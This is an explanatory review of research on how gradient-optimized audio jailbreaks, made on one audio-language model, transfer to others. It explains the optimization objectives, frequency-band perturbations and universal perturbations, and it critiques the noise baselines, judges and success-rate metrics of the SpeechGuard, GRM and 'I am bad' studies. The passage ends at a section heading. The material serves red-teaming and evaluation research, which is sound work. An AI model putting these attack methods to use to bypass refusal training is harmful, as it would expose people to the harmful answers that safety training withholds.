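# Measured transfer of optimized audio jailbreaks between open audio-language models

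## What an audio jailbreak transfer test measures

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. Its developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets it to answer one anyway. Some jailbreaks rely on wording, such as by wrapping the request in a story. To make an optimized audio jailbreak, an algorithm with access to the model's internal values adjusts the waveform in small steps until the model complies.

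That adjustment requires the model's weights, which companies that sell access to closed models keep private. An attacker can still prepare the audio on an open model and play it to a different one. If the audio works there too, it has transferred. Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) say in *SpeechGuard* that they were the first to study the jailbreaking of audio-language models, and their study already included transfer between models. Later groups tested more models. Their percentages are hard to compare because the studies differ in which requests they count, how many attempts they allow and what they accept as a success.

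### From the recording to the answer

A digital recording is a sequence of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of sound. The audio encoder, a neural network that many developers take from the speech recognition system Whisper, converts this sequence into a much shorter sequence of vectors. An adapter, sometimes a single trained layer, maps those vectors into the space in which the language backbone represents words. The backbone, originally a text-only language model, processes them as it would a written prompt and produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *FireRedAudio* (2026) describes a model whose encoder starts as a copy of the one in Whisper-large-v3 and produces 50 vectors per second of audio. The adapter reduces these to 12.5 per second, so the backbone receives a ten-second request as 125 vectors.

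Models of this kind feed the backbone continuous vectors, whose values can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Other models first round the vectors with a quantizer, which replaces each one with entries from a fixed, learned codebook. The backbone then receives the entry numbers as discrete audio tokens, much like words from an enlarged vocabulary. *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) treats continuous and discrete input as the two main ways of connecting sound to a language model. Discrete tokens can make the adapter unnecessary, and *Beyond Transcription* (2026), which trains one model of each type, skips the adapter stage for the discrete one. Quantization loses detail, which *UALM* (2025) gives as a reason to prefer continuous input. The encoder alone does not determine which type of input a model uses, since the audio tokenizer in *LongCat-Next* (2026) also begins with a Whisper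 encoder and then quantizes its output.

If a perturbation is too small to change which codebook entry any vector is rounded to, the backbone receives the same tokens as before, and the perturbation has no effect.

Cascaded systems transcribe speech with a separate speech recognition model and pass only the text to the language model, so a perturbation can affect the language model only by changing the transcript. *AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these systems from the end-to-end models described above, which the optimized attacks target.

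### The objective and its need for gradients

An optimizer needs a number to push down, and "gives a harmful answer" is not a number. Both Peri and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use a stand-in that earlier researchers developed for text attacks. They write down an affirmative opening, a sentence in which the model agrees and restates the request, and search for the perturbation that makes this opening as likely as possible:

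$$\min_{\delta}\; -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p\,(y_t \mid x+\delta,\; y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) \qquad \text{with } x+\delta \text{ a valid recording}$$

Here *x* is the original recording, *δ* is the perturbation, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the chosen opening, and *p* is the probability that the surrogate model gives each token after the audio and the tokens before it. The sum is the cross-entropy between the surrogate's predictions and the opening, and it falls to zero when the surrogate gives the opening a probability of 1. A sample-specific perturbation minimizes this sum for one recording. For a universal perturbation, the attacker averages the sum over many recordings and looks for a single *δ* that lowers the average.

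The method relies on the observation that a model that begins its answer by agreeing tends to continue complying. But an answer can also open with agreement and then give only generalities, so a low cross-entropy does not count as a jailbreak, and someone has to check the full answer.

Five seconds of sound contain about 80,000 samples, and the attacker must know which way to move each one. Testing them one at a time would take some 80,000 runs of the model for a single small step. The gradient, which lists the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each sample, gives all the directions in one backward pass through backbone, adapter and encoder. Computing it requires the model's weights, and every operation along the way must be differentiable. A quantizer blocks the gradient because its output stays constant under small changes and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.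 There are ways around this, and Chen and colleagues mention one attack, AdvWave, that handles the rounding with a two-phase procedure. Their own algorithms need exact gradients, so Chen and colleagues optimize only on continuous models and attack discrete ones by transfer.

### The test and its rates

In a transfer test, researchers optimize the audio on the surrogate model until it works there or they reach a set number of steps. They then play the audio, unchanged, to the target model, usually by passing in the file rather than through a loudspeaker, and a judge marks whether the answer is a jailbreak. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish transfer attacks from direct ones by whether the attacker builds the attack on a different system from the one under test.

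Peri and colleagues stop optimizing as soon as the surrogate gives an unsafe and relevant answer, whereas Chen and colleagues run a fixed number of steps. Audio from an optimizer that stops at the first success barely gets past the surrogate's refusal, so it may fail on a model that processes the sound slightly differently.

The *white-box rate* is the share of tested requests for which the finished audio jailbreaks the surrogate. The *transfer rate* is the share for which the same audio jailbreaks the target. The transfer rate divided by the white-box rate measures how much of the attack's success carries over to the target. This ratio is meaningful only if both rates cover the same requests and count successes the same way. If a team tests the target only with audio that worked on the surrogate, the white-box rate among the tested requests is 100%, so the ratio equals the transfer rate.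 Otherwise, a ratio of one tenth does not necessarily mean that a tenth of the audio that jailbroke the surrogate also jailbroke the target, because the attack may have succeeded on different requests for each model.

Peri and colleagues also use "transfer" to mean adding a perturbation made for one recording to another recording on the same model. Attackers build universal perturbations to get this kind of reuse across requests. It should be reported in a separate column from transfer between models.

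### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A team records 100 harmful requests, and a surrogate model refuses all of them. The team then uses the surrogate to optimize a sample-specific perturbation for each recording, with a white-box rate of 90%. The target model refuses 80 of the plain recordings and answers the other 20. When the team plays each optimized recording to the target once, the target answers 28 requests: the same 20, plus 8 of the 80 it had refused. The team then adds random noise, as loud as the perturbations, to the plain recordings of those 80 requests and plays each one once. The target answers 4.

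| What the team counts on the target | Jailbreaks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized audio, all requests, one trial | 28 of 100 | 28% |
| Optimized audio, requests first refused, one trial | 8 of 80 | 10% |
| Optimized audio, requests first refused, any success in ten trials | 8 to 52 of 80 | 10% to 65% |
| Random noise, requests first refused, one trial | 4 of 80 | 5% |
| Random noise, requests first refused, any success in three trials | 4 to 11 of 80 | 5% to 14% |

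Most of the 28% are requests that the target would have answered anyway. Dividing 28% by the white-box rate of 90% gives a ratio of 31%. For the 80 refused requests, the ratio is 11%, assuming the white-box rate for them is also 90%.

The wide range for ten trials comes from randomness in the target. Many models choose words partly at random, so the same audio can fail once and succeed the next time. Suppose each of the 80 requests has a 10% chance of success in every trial. The chance of at least one success in ten trials is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If instead 8 requests succeed every time and 72 never do, repeated trials don't raise the share that succeed at least once. Success per trial is 10% in both cases, but success per prompt is 65% in the first and 10% in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in text models when they raised the temperature, which controls how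 random the choice of words is. Average success in a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts kept rising.

With one try each, noise succeeds half as often as the optimized audio, so the surrogate's gradients account for about 5 percentage points of the success rate. Noise given three tries may even succeed more often than optimized audio given one. Peri and colleagues count a success in any of three tries for their noise baseline, which makes it demanding, and on the public model SpeechGPT it beat the transferred audio.

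The baseline success rate, without any optimized attack, can be high. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, played 100 plainly spoken harmful requests to ten open models and got harmful answers to 7.1% on average, with a range from 0% to 22% by model. They then tried up to 20 versions of each recording with ordinary edits such as noise, echo or a change of pitch, and counted a request as successful if any version worked. The average rose to 22.3% without any gradient-based optimization. They had turned off random sampling, so the rise came from the edits and the repeated attempts rather than random variation in the models' wording. Repeated attempts can have a larger effect in text. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak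 in the study that supplied those requests had reached 88%, according to a different judge.

Part of that 83% is due to the requests, many of which were barely harmful. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that clearly broke the provider's policy. Peri and colleagues guard against this by keeping only questions that two strong text models refused to answer.

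To correct for the baseline, Peri and colleagues count only recordings to which the model first gave a safe answer. Chen and colleagues drop requests that succeed without an attack, and report success both per trial and per prompt over ten trials. Exclusion is sensible but incomplete, because a request that the target answers three times in ten without an attack may be refused in the first check, stay in the test, and later count as a jailbreak that the perturbation did not cause. Exclusion also gives each target a different denominator, and a target that refuses few requests is tested only on those it refuses most reliably.

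### What the judge decides

Thousands of answers are too many to read, so most studies use an automatic judge, a language model or classifier that gives a yes-or-no verdict on each request and answer. The criteria for success differ between studies. Peri and colleagues use Claude 2.1 to check that each answer is both unsafe and relevant, because speech models often mishear a request and produce something alarming about another subject. Feng and colleagues ask whether the answer materially complies, with concrete and usable content. Chen and colleagues use a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, whose instructions exclude vague answers and answers that merely discuss the topic. But in their second scenario, where the attacker's audio follows an innocent user's speech, an attack succeeds if the answer begins with the sentence the attacker chose, even if that sentence is harmless.

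Even judges built to answer the same question make different errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares several judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators. GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 88% of cases and Llama Guard in about 80%. The judge that accompanied GCG, a method for finding text suffixes, had similar overall agreement but flagged 23% of harmless answers as jailbreaks.

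A judge's false positives distort the reported success rate most when true success is rare, as it often is in transfer tests. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if *a* is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is the judge's true-positive rate times *a*, plus its false-positive rate times (1 − *a*). Suppose a hypothetical judge catches 90% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers. A true white-box rate of 90% would appear as 82%, which is tolerable, but a true transfer rate of 5% would appear as 14%. The ratio of transfer to white-box success would triple, from under 6% to 17%, even though the same judge scored both.

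A comparison can be unfair even when one judge scores every model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's answers perform worse on other models' answers, in many cases near chance, and a transfer test always changes the model. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) scored one set of text attacks with several judges, and GPT-4o's verdicts led to the same classification as Llama Guard 3's in only 8 of 11 test conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend that studies report a judge's accuracy separately for each target model. Feng and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and found good agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.858, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but that figure pools all ten models, so it doesn't show whether the judge was more lenient with some than with others.

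## A test on purpose-built models with one common encoder: SpeechGuard, 2024

Peri and colleagues at Amazon built four audio-language models, attacked each one using its own gradients, and played the resulting audio to the other three. They also tested one public model, SpeechGPT, but left out two others, LLASM and Pengi, because those two had too little safety training for a jailbreak to mean much.

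All four in-house models use the same audio encoder, a 24-layer Conformer (a network that combines convolution with attention) with 300 million parameters. The team trained it on more than 300,000 hours of speech and then froze it. Each model learned its own weighted average of the 24 layers' outputs and its own adapter of two convolutional layers, so the backbones can receive different vectors for the same sound.

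Two of the models use Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) as their backbone, and two use Mistral-7B-Instruct (7 billion). The "one-stage" Flan-T5 model was trained directly on answering spoken questions, while the "two-stage" model was first trained on speech recognition with 2,500 hours of recordings. Both Mistral models were trained in the same two stages, but the backbone of one, Mistral-FT, had also been fine-tuned on written safety examples.

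Neither backbone came with explicit safety training. The models learned to refuse mainly from 150 hours of synthesized speech paired with written answers, a mix of ordinary instructions and safety examples. The model an attacker works on therefore has much in common with the others, which is why Peri and colleagues call the test "grey-box".

### The recordings and the judge

The test set has 180 harmful questions, read aloud by fifteen speakers of American English. Each question appears at two sampling rates, which makes 360 recordings, but these give less information than 360 separate questions would.

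Before any attack, Mistral-FT answered 302 of the 360 recordings safely and relevantly, and its attack results are percentages of those 302. The published percentages imply denominators of 351 for each Flan-T5 model and 292 for Mistral.

The team checked Claude 2.1's judgments against hand labels for 100 answers from the in-house models, and its F1 scores were above 80% for both safety and relevance. A high F1 score for safety requires the judge to flag most of the unsafe answers and to be right most of the time when it flags one. The check included no answers from SpeechGPT. *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping team, reports that a similar judge flagged only 65% of the answers that human annotators labelled unsafe. If Claude 2.1 missed a comparable share, the true jailbreak rates in the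 2024 study are higher than the reported ones, for noise as well as for optimized audio.

### White-box attacks and random noise

The attacks succeeded for 93.4% to 97.0% of recordings when tested on the model they were optimized against. They needed roughly half as many optimization steps to succeed against the Mistral models as against the Flan-T5 models.

The perturbations were extremely quiet. Peri and colleagues measure loudness by the signal-to-perturbation ratio, which compares the energy of the original recording *x* with that of the perturbation *δ*:

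$$\text{SPR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

A ratio of 60 decibels (dB) means that the speech has a million times the energy of the perturbation. The averages for the four models were between 62 and 68 dB. The team set no upper limit on the perturbation's loudness, because the attacks succeeded while it was still far below any reasonable limit.

For comparison, SpeechGuard added white noise to the plain recordings at signal-to-noise ratios of 60 dB, slightly louder than the optimized perturbations, and 30 dB, which has a thousand times the noise energy of 60 dB. Even with three tries at each level, noise jailbroke at most 7.3% of recordings on any in-house model. That is far below the white-box rates, so the gradients clearly matter on the surrogate itself.

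### Transfer among the four models

The table gives success rates in percent, with the surrogate models across the top and white-box rates in parentheses.

| Target model | Recordings | Flan-T5, one-stage | Flan-T5, two-stage | Mistral | Mistral-FT | Noise at 30 dB | Noise at 60 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, one-stage | 351 | (93.4) | 3.7 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Flan-T5, two-stage | 351 | 6.0 | (95.2) | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
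| Mistral | 292 | 17.8 | 14.2 | (96.6) | 19.5 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-FT | 302 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 11.9 | (97.0) | 7.3 | 5.0 |

The twelve transfer rates average 8.0%, and the four white-box rates in the table average 95.6%. In the abstract of the published version, Peri and colleagues give these averages as 10% and 90%, which look like loose rounding. Transferred audio succeeded much more often on the Mistral models (13.6%) than on the Flan-T5 models (2.5%).

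Each target was most vulnerable to audio from the other model with the same backbone. For Mistral-FT the margin was one recording, with 36 successes compared to 35 for audio from the one-stage Flan-T5 model. All four models share one encoder, so the table cannot show how much of the transfer depends on it.

Transferred audio clearly outperforms noise only when Mistral is the target. Audio from the other three models jailbroke Mistral on between about 41 and 57 of its 292 recordings, while noise did so on 10 at most, even with three tries. Some of Mistral's refusals were probably fragile, since it had failed on almost a fifth of the recordings before any attack, but noise should also have overcome fragile refusals, and it overcame few.

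The evidence for Mistral-FT is weaker. Audio from two surrogates succeeded nearly 12% of the time, against 7.3% for the louder noise. The one-stage Flan-T5 audio succeeded on 35 recordings and the louder noise on 22, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors if all recordings were independent. The third surrogate's 6.6% falls between the two noise rates. However, noise had three tries, so its success rate in a single try could be as low as a third of the figure in the table. The comparison therefore probably understates how well the transferred audio worked.

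On the Flan-T5 targets, only audio from the other Flan-T5 model did noticeably better than noise, with success rates of 3.7% against 0.6% for noise on one target and 6.0% against 2.8% on the other. Audio from the Mistral models did about as well as noise. On the one-stage target, the Mistral audio succeeded on at most four recordings, and audio from Mistral-FT succeeded on none. Peri and colleagues conclude that perturbations can jailbreak a different model with "reasonable success", which describes the Mistral targets but hardly applies to the others.

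### Transfer to SpeechGPT

SpeechGPT, which has a Llama-7B backbone, comes from a different team and gives a more realistic test of an unfamiliar target. It gave safe, relevant answers to only 158 of the 360 recordings. On these, audio from the one-stage Flan-T5 model succeeded 6.3% of the time and audio from the two-stage model 10.4%. Random noise succeeded 20.3% of the time at 30 dB and 22.2% at 60 dB.

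Random noise succeeded more often partly because it had three tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success on every recording, success rates of 20.3% and 22.2% in three tries would correspond to 7.3% and 8.0% in one. One transfer rate is below that range and the other is above it. On this assumption, the transferred audio did about as well as one try with random noise, and there is no sign that the surrogates' gradients helped.

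The noise may not have caused the jailbreaks. Increasing its energy a thousandfold made no visible difference, and at 60 dB it barely changes a recording. SpeechGPT may instead refuse some questions inconsistently, so that playing a recording a second or third time is enough to get an answer. Playing the unaltered recordings three more times would have tested this.

Raw transfer rates can therefore rank targets misleadingly. Audio from the two-stage Flan-T5 model jailbroke SpeechGPT at a rate of 10.4% and Mistral-FT at 6.6%, but noise also jailbroke SpeechGPT about three to four times as often as Mistral-FT, so the higher transfer rate does not show that SpeechGPT is the easier target for a transfer attack. Audio from the same surrogate jailbroke Mistral at a rate of 14.2%, which is only slightly higher than its rate on SpeechGPT but at least four times the rate for noise on Mistral.

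### Other recordings and added noise

Peri and colleagues tested whether perturbations could be reused across questions on the same model. For each question, they drew ten perturbations at random from successful attacks and cut or repeated each one to fit the new recording. They counted a jailbreak if any of the ten worked. The jailbreak rates were 5.1% for both Flan-T5 models, 8.2% for Mistral and 7.9% for Mistral-FT.

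The main text describes this as on a par with random noise, and an appendix as slightly better. Both descriptions are defensible, because these perturbations had ten tries and noise had three. If tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, the perturbations' 7.9% success rate over ten tries on Mistral-FT works out to 0.8% per try, compared with 1.7% to 2.5% for noise. On the one-stage Flan-T5 model, the perturbations did better than noise, at about 0.5% per try compared with 0.2% or less.

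White noise is a crude control for transfer between models, because it lacks the structure of an optimized perturbation, and perhaps any sound with such structure would disturb the target. This experiment suggests, however, that what transferred to Mistral was specific to the recording. On Mistral, perturbations from its own gradients succeeded on only 8.2% of other questions in ten tries, while perturbations that other models had produced for the same recording succeeded on 14.2% to 19.5%. The mismatch in length weakens this argument, because cutting or repeating a perturbation may have damaged it, as Peri and colleagues suggest.

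The perturbations were also fragile. The team tested a defence that added white noise to the audio before it reached the model it was optimized for. Without the defence, the attacks succeeded 90.3% to 93.9% of the time. Noise at 60 dB cut this to between 2.9% and 8.1%, and noise at 48 dB cut it to 4.4% or less. Playback through a loudspeaker in an ordinary room would probably add much more noise than that, so the measured transfer rates are a poor guide to how well the attacks would work over the air.

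Faint noise reduced the attack's success on Mistral more than a change of surrogate did. Audio optimized on Mistral itself succeeded 2.9% of the time with noise added at 60 dB, whereas audio optimized on the other three models succeeded at least 14.2% of the time without added noise. The noise had about six times the energy of an average Mistral perturbation and could drown it out. Transferred audio keeps its perturbation intact, and some of that pattern evidently still works on a model with a different backbone.

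An attacker who optimized against the two-stage Flan-T5 model with a 24 dB noise defence in place still succeeded 68.2% of the time. The average speech-to-perturbation ratio was 10 dB, meaning the perturbation had about a tenth of the energy of the speech, and it would be much easier to hear. Peri and colleagues tried this louder audio only on the model they had optimized it for, so they did not measure whether it also transfers better.

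### How far the rates generalize

The perturbations in the main transfer test were very quiet and, because of early stopping, barely sufficient. More steps or a louder perturbation might have produced higher transfer rates, so the published rates apply only to this particular attack and are not an upper limit on transfer.

Early stopping also raises the white-box success rate. An attack counts as successful if the judge accepts the surrogate's answer at any step before the limit, so each attack has many chances to succeed, including through an error by the judge. The finished audio is then tested on a target model whose answers did not affect when the attack stopped. This difference in procedure accounts for some of the gap between 95.6% and 8.0%.

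The similar training of the four models may have raised the transfer rates. They learned to refuse from the same kind of data, and the audio that worked on Mistral did no better on SpeechGPT than a single attempt with noise. A test on one outside model with 158 usable recordings is too small to establish how much the similarity contributed, especially since SpeechGPT also differs from the in-house models in how well it understands speech. About a quarter of its answers to the harmful questions were irrelevant.

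Other researchers cannot rerun the experiment on the same models because Peri and colleagues did not release the models or the training data, citing the risk of misuse. They were considering releasing the test recordings. In 2025, Alexos and colleagues still knew of no public collection of jailbreak questions read by people, and they evaluated their own models on 66 synthesized recordings.

Alexos and colleagues found that even the white-box rate can vary considerably within one family of models. As in the 2024 study, they used Flan-T5-XL as the backbone and a Conformer with the same number of layers and vector size. Under their strongest attack, a model with ordinary safety training answered safely 48.5% of the time, whereas similar models in the 2024 study resisted on fewer than 7% of recordings. Adversarial training, in which the model learns to refuse perturbed versions of harmful questions,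 raised the safe share to 71.2%. The cause of the gap between the studies is unclear because they differ in training data, test questions and attack strength. Alexos and colleagues tested only white-box attacks.

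## Universal perturbations and other studies of 2025 and 2026

Peri and colleagues optimized a separate perturbation for each recording and stopped as soon as it worked. A universal perturbation can't depend on the details of any one recording, and it may also depend less on the details of one model. In *GRM*, Wang, Na and colleagues (2026) made one universal perturbation for each of four public audio-language models and tested it on the other three. Most of the perturbations lost much of their effect on the other models, but the one for Qwen2.5-Omni succeeded on about 70% of requests on two of them, far above any transfer rate in SpeechGuard.

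### The perturbations and the test set

The four models are Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and LLaMA-Omni2, with roughly 7 billion parameters each, and MERaLiON-2, with 10 billion. All four use Whisper-large-v3 as their audio encoder. Whisper first converts up to 30 seconds of sound into a Mel spectrogram, a grid of 128 frequency bands and 3,000 time steps. Each entry in the grid gives the sound's energy in one band at one time step. Wang and colleagues add their perturbation to this grid rather than to the waveform.

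They wanted the attacked model to keep transcribing ordinary speech correctly, so they looked for frequency bands that matter a lot for the jailbreak and little for transcription. Each band *k* gets a score:

$$\text{score}(k) = \frac{G_{\text{jailbreak}}(k)}{G_{\text{transcript}}(k)+\epsilon}$$

The numerator measures how strongly band *k* affects the cross-entropy of the affirmative opening. It is the sum of the absolute derivatives of this cross-entropy with respect to the band's entries, over the time steps that contain speech. The denominator is the same sum for the cross-entropy of the correct transcript, which the team computes with Whisper. The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero.

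On three of the models, the perturbation covers only the 48 highest-scoring bands. On Qwen2.5-Omni this barely worked, and even with 96 bands the white-box rate was only 25.96%. The team therefore extended that model's perturbation to all 128 bands, which raised the rate to 87.50%.

Wang and colleagues took the requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful instructions, and converted them to synthetic speech. They optimized the perturbations on 80% of the requests and tested on the remaining 104. They played each test recording to each model once and used Llama Guard 3 to classify the answer. Their results count all 104 requests, including those that a model answers without any attack.

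| Model | Plain recordings | Own perturbation (white-box) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 19.23% | 92.31% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 19.23% | 87.50% |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 25.96% | 81.73% |
| MERaLiON-2 | 6.73% | 92.31% |
| Average | 17.79% | 88.46% |

The attack pairs the perturbed audio with a written instruction that asks for a detailed answer and tells the model to begin with the same affirmative opening that the perturbation was optimized to produce. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether the plain recordings also came with this instruction. If they did not, the first column understates how often the instruction would have worked without a perturbation.

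In a control test on Qwen2-Audio, random noise within the same limits as the perturbation succeeded on 22 of 104 requests (21.15%), compared with 20 of 104 for the plain recordings. The noise was a variant of the attack, so it presumably came with the instruction too. On that model, at least, most of the attack's success clearly came from the optimization.

All the rates Wang and colleagues report are high compared with other work. A single random edit per recording gave averages of 54.09% and 56.97% for two different sets of edits, whereas Feng and colleagues reached only 22.3% with up to 20 edits. The two studies use different models, requests and judges, but the written instruction probably explains part of the difference, and it would also raise transfer rates.

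### Transfer between the four models

Four surrogates with three other targets each give twelve transfer rates. Wang and colleagues report that success drops in most cases, often with worse transcription, and conclude that the attack is largely model-specific. They see this as evidence that each model responds to different frequencies, which fits their finding that the highest-scoring bands vary between models.

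They single out Qwen2.5-Omni as a partial exception. Its perturbation succeeded on 74 of the 104 requests (71.15%) on LLaMA-Omni2 and 73 (70.19%) on MERaLiON-2, about four fifths of the 87.50% success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni itself.

These rates include requests that the targets would have answered anyway, but those requests cannot account for much of the rates. LLaMA-Omni2 answered 27 plain recordings and refused 77. Even if the perturbation succeeded on all 27, it must also have succeeded on at least 47 of the 77 refused requests, or 61%. MERaLiON-2 answered only 7 plain recordings, so by the same reasoning the rate among refused requests was between 68% and 75%.

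Wang and colleagues measured the word error rate on 500 harmless clips of people reading aloud. This rate is the number of words a model gets wrong, leaves out or adds when it transcribes a recording, as a share of the words spoken. The perturbation from Qwen2.5-Omni raised the rate on both target models, from 11.04% to 42.96% on LLaMA-Omni2 and from 4.93% to 28.96% on MERaLiON-2.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the broader frequency coverage may partly explain both the stronger transfer and the damage to transcription. They add that strong transfer tends to appear with stronger perturbations. Their experiment can't confirm either point, because Qwen2.5-Omni is the only surrogate whose perturbation covered all the bands in the transfer test, and something else unusual about that model could be responsible. The team also made full-coverage perturbations for Qwen2-Audio, with white-box rates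 of 78.85% and 76.92%, and could have tested the effect of coverage directly by playing them to the other models. To test the effect of strength, the team would have had to vary the size of the perturbation while keeping the bands fixed.

### Whether damaged speech explains the exception

The attacks may transfer only because they damage the speech. A model may refuse a request because it recognizes a dangerous word, and if the sound is poor enough, it may miss that word but still recognize enough of the request to give a harmful answer. In that case, any other damage would work as well as damage computed from the surrogate's gradients.

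The random edits, which were made without gradients, allow a rough check of this. One set comes from Best-of-N jailbreaking, a method that normally keeps editing a recording until some version works, and the other comes from the Jailbreak-AudioBench benchmark.

| Audio played to the target | LLaMA-Omni2: jailbreaks | LLaMA-Omni2: word errors | MERaLiON-2: jailbreaks | MERaLiON-2: word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
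| Plain recording | 25.96% | 11.04% | 6.73% | 4.93% |
| Random edit, Jailbreak-AudioBench | 51.92% | 30.81% | 44.23% | 12.61% |
| Random edit, Best-of-N | 68.27% | 74.60% | 50.96% | 54.35% |
| Perturbation from Qwen2.5-Omni | 71.15% | 42.96% | 70.19% | 28.96% |
| Target's own perturbation | 81.73% | 15.51% | 92.31% | 6.71% |

On LLaMA-Omni2, the transferred perturbation succeeded on three more requests than a random Best-of-N edit, a difference well within chance. On MERaLiON-2, it succeeded on 20 more. It caused far fewer word errors than the Best-of-N edits on both models. Linear interpolation between the two kinds of edit suggests that an edit with the same word error rate as the transferred perturbation would succeed roughly 56% of the time on LLaMA-Omni2 and 47% on MERaLiON-2. The transferred perturbation's success rates were 15 and 23 percentage points higher, and by this estimate,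 damage to the audio does not explain those differences.

That estimate is crude because it rests on two points per model, the edits change the voice and speed of the speech as well as its clarity, and the word errors were measured on different recordings from the jailbreaks. It still suggests that damage explains much of the success on LLaMA-Omni2 and less of it on MERaLiON-2.

Measurements of sound quality are also evidence that damage to the audio does not fully explain the targets' trouble with transcription. Wang and colleagues rebuilt waveforms from the perturbed spectrograms and computed STOI, which measures how intelligible speech is to people and has a maximum of 1. The full-coverage perturbation from Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.978, and the narrower perturbations from the other models scored 0.978 or 0.979, so covering all the bands hardly made the speech harder for people to understand.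 The targets' trouble must come mostly from the way they process this particular pattern.

A target could have a high word error rate even if it recognized every word of the speech. The team measured the rate by asking the model to transcribe a clip, and the perturbation pushes models towards an affirmative opening, so a target might add a few words before an otherwise correct transcript. Reading the transcripts would show whether the errors came from added words or misrecognized speech.

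The judge, Llama Guard 3, is another source of doubt. Three people checked 20 of Qwen2-Audio's answers for each method. For Qwen2-Audio's own perturbation, they found 17.3 jailbreaks on average and the judge found 18. For the Best-of-N edits, they found 7.7 on average and the judge found 10. The judge seems to overcount more when the speech is badly damaged, though 20 answers are few. If it overcounted as much for the transferred perturbation as for the Best-of-N edits, both transfer rates would fall to about 55%, which is still far above the rates for plain recordings. The rates for the random edits would fall too.

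Random noise over all 128 bands, loud enough to cause the same word error rates on LLaMA-Omni2 and MERaLiON-2, would have been a better control than the edits. The team ran a noise control only on Qwen2-Audio, where it left the word error rate almost unchanged at 3.29%, so that control can't show what happens when noise does interfere with transcription.

### What a single universal perturbation can establish

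Each transfer rate describes a single perturbation. With 104 requests, the standard error of a rate near 70% is about 4.4 percentage points, but this accounts only for the choice of requests. A perturbation optimized from a different random start might have transferred much better or worse. In SpeechGuard, by contrast, each rate averages over hundreds of separately optimized perturbations.

Another of the team's experiments suggests how much the result can vary. When the team scored the frequency bands with a faster version of Whisper, 28% of the chosen bands for LLaMA-Omni2 stayed the same, and the white-box rate fell from 81.73% to about 55%. On Qwen2-Audio, 73% of the bands stayed the same and the rate fell by 3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the transfer test with these perturbations.

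The four models accept spectrograms of the same format, so the team can move a perturbation directly from one to another. The test therefore also skips a step that an attacker who can only send a sound file would face, which is finding a waveform that produces the perturbed spectrogram. An exact match may not exist, because neighbouring time steps overlap and share some of the same sound. Wang and colleagues describe rebuilding waveforms to measure sound quality, but the attack adds the perturbation inside the model's own processing.

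Small inaccuracies in the rebuilt sound could reduce the attack's success. Slight smoothing of the attack audio cut success on Qwen2-Audio from 92.31% to 56.73%, while added random noise only lowered it to 91.35%. Peri and colleagues, by contrast, had found that faint noise cut the success of their much quieter perturbations to a few percent. Most of the perturbations in *GRM* still weakened on other models, so resistance to noise doesn't guarantee transfer.

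### Perturbations that the encoder hears as words

Researchers also use "universal" for perturbations that they have tested on only one model. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) worked with SALMONN-7B, which combines Whisper with a second encoder for non-speech sounds and uses the text model Vicuna as its backbone. They gave the model harmful requests as text, accompanied by the optimized audio. They optimized the audio to make the model more likely to produce 66 insulting sentences, rather than an affirmative opening, and then tested whether the same audio got it to comply with other requests.

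The researchers collected 140 requests that SALMONN refused without an attack, 20 in each of seven categories. Mixtral, a text model, judged the answers, and the researchers also checked them by hand. The best audio succeeded on up to 65% of the requests in the category closest to the insulting sentences. It also worked in categories the team had not optimized it for, such as illegal activity.

Gupta and colleagues optimized a one-second burst of noise on four of five recordings and placed it in front of the fifth, holding out each recording in turn. Success rates ranged from 20.0% to 36.7% and averaged 28.3%, compared with 8% for unoptimized random noise. A burst optimized on all five recordings and played on its own had a 40.0% success rate. These results show reuse across requests and recordings, but the first version of the paper has no test on another model.

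The analysis by Gupta and colleagues suggests why some audio jailbreaks might transfer. Whisper often transcribed their optimized audio as hateful speech in the first person, although people hear it as noise or music. If a perturbation works because the model recognizes certain words in it, then another model that recognizes the same words should respond similarly, even if its internal vectors are different. The researchers leave this as a question for future work and contrast it with image jailbreaks, which earlier work had found to transfer poorly.

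Their own results include successes that this idea can't explain. When they forced the perturbation to be inconspicuous, Whisper's transcript stayed the same as for the original recording, so it showed no hidden words, yet the audio still succeeded on 7% to 40% of requests. Hidden words may not cause the successes of conspicuous perturbations either, and a simple test would be to have an ordinary synthetic voice speak the transcribed words to SALMONN. If the idea is right, conspicuous perturbations should transfer better than inconspicuous ones, which researchers could test with the method's existing audio.

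### Attacks on the target itself

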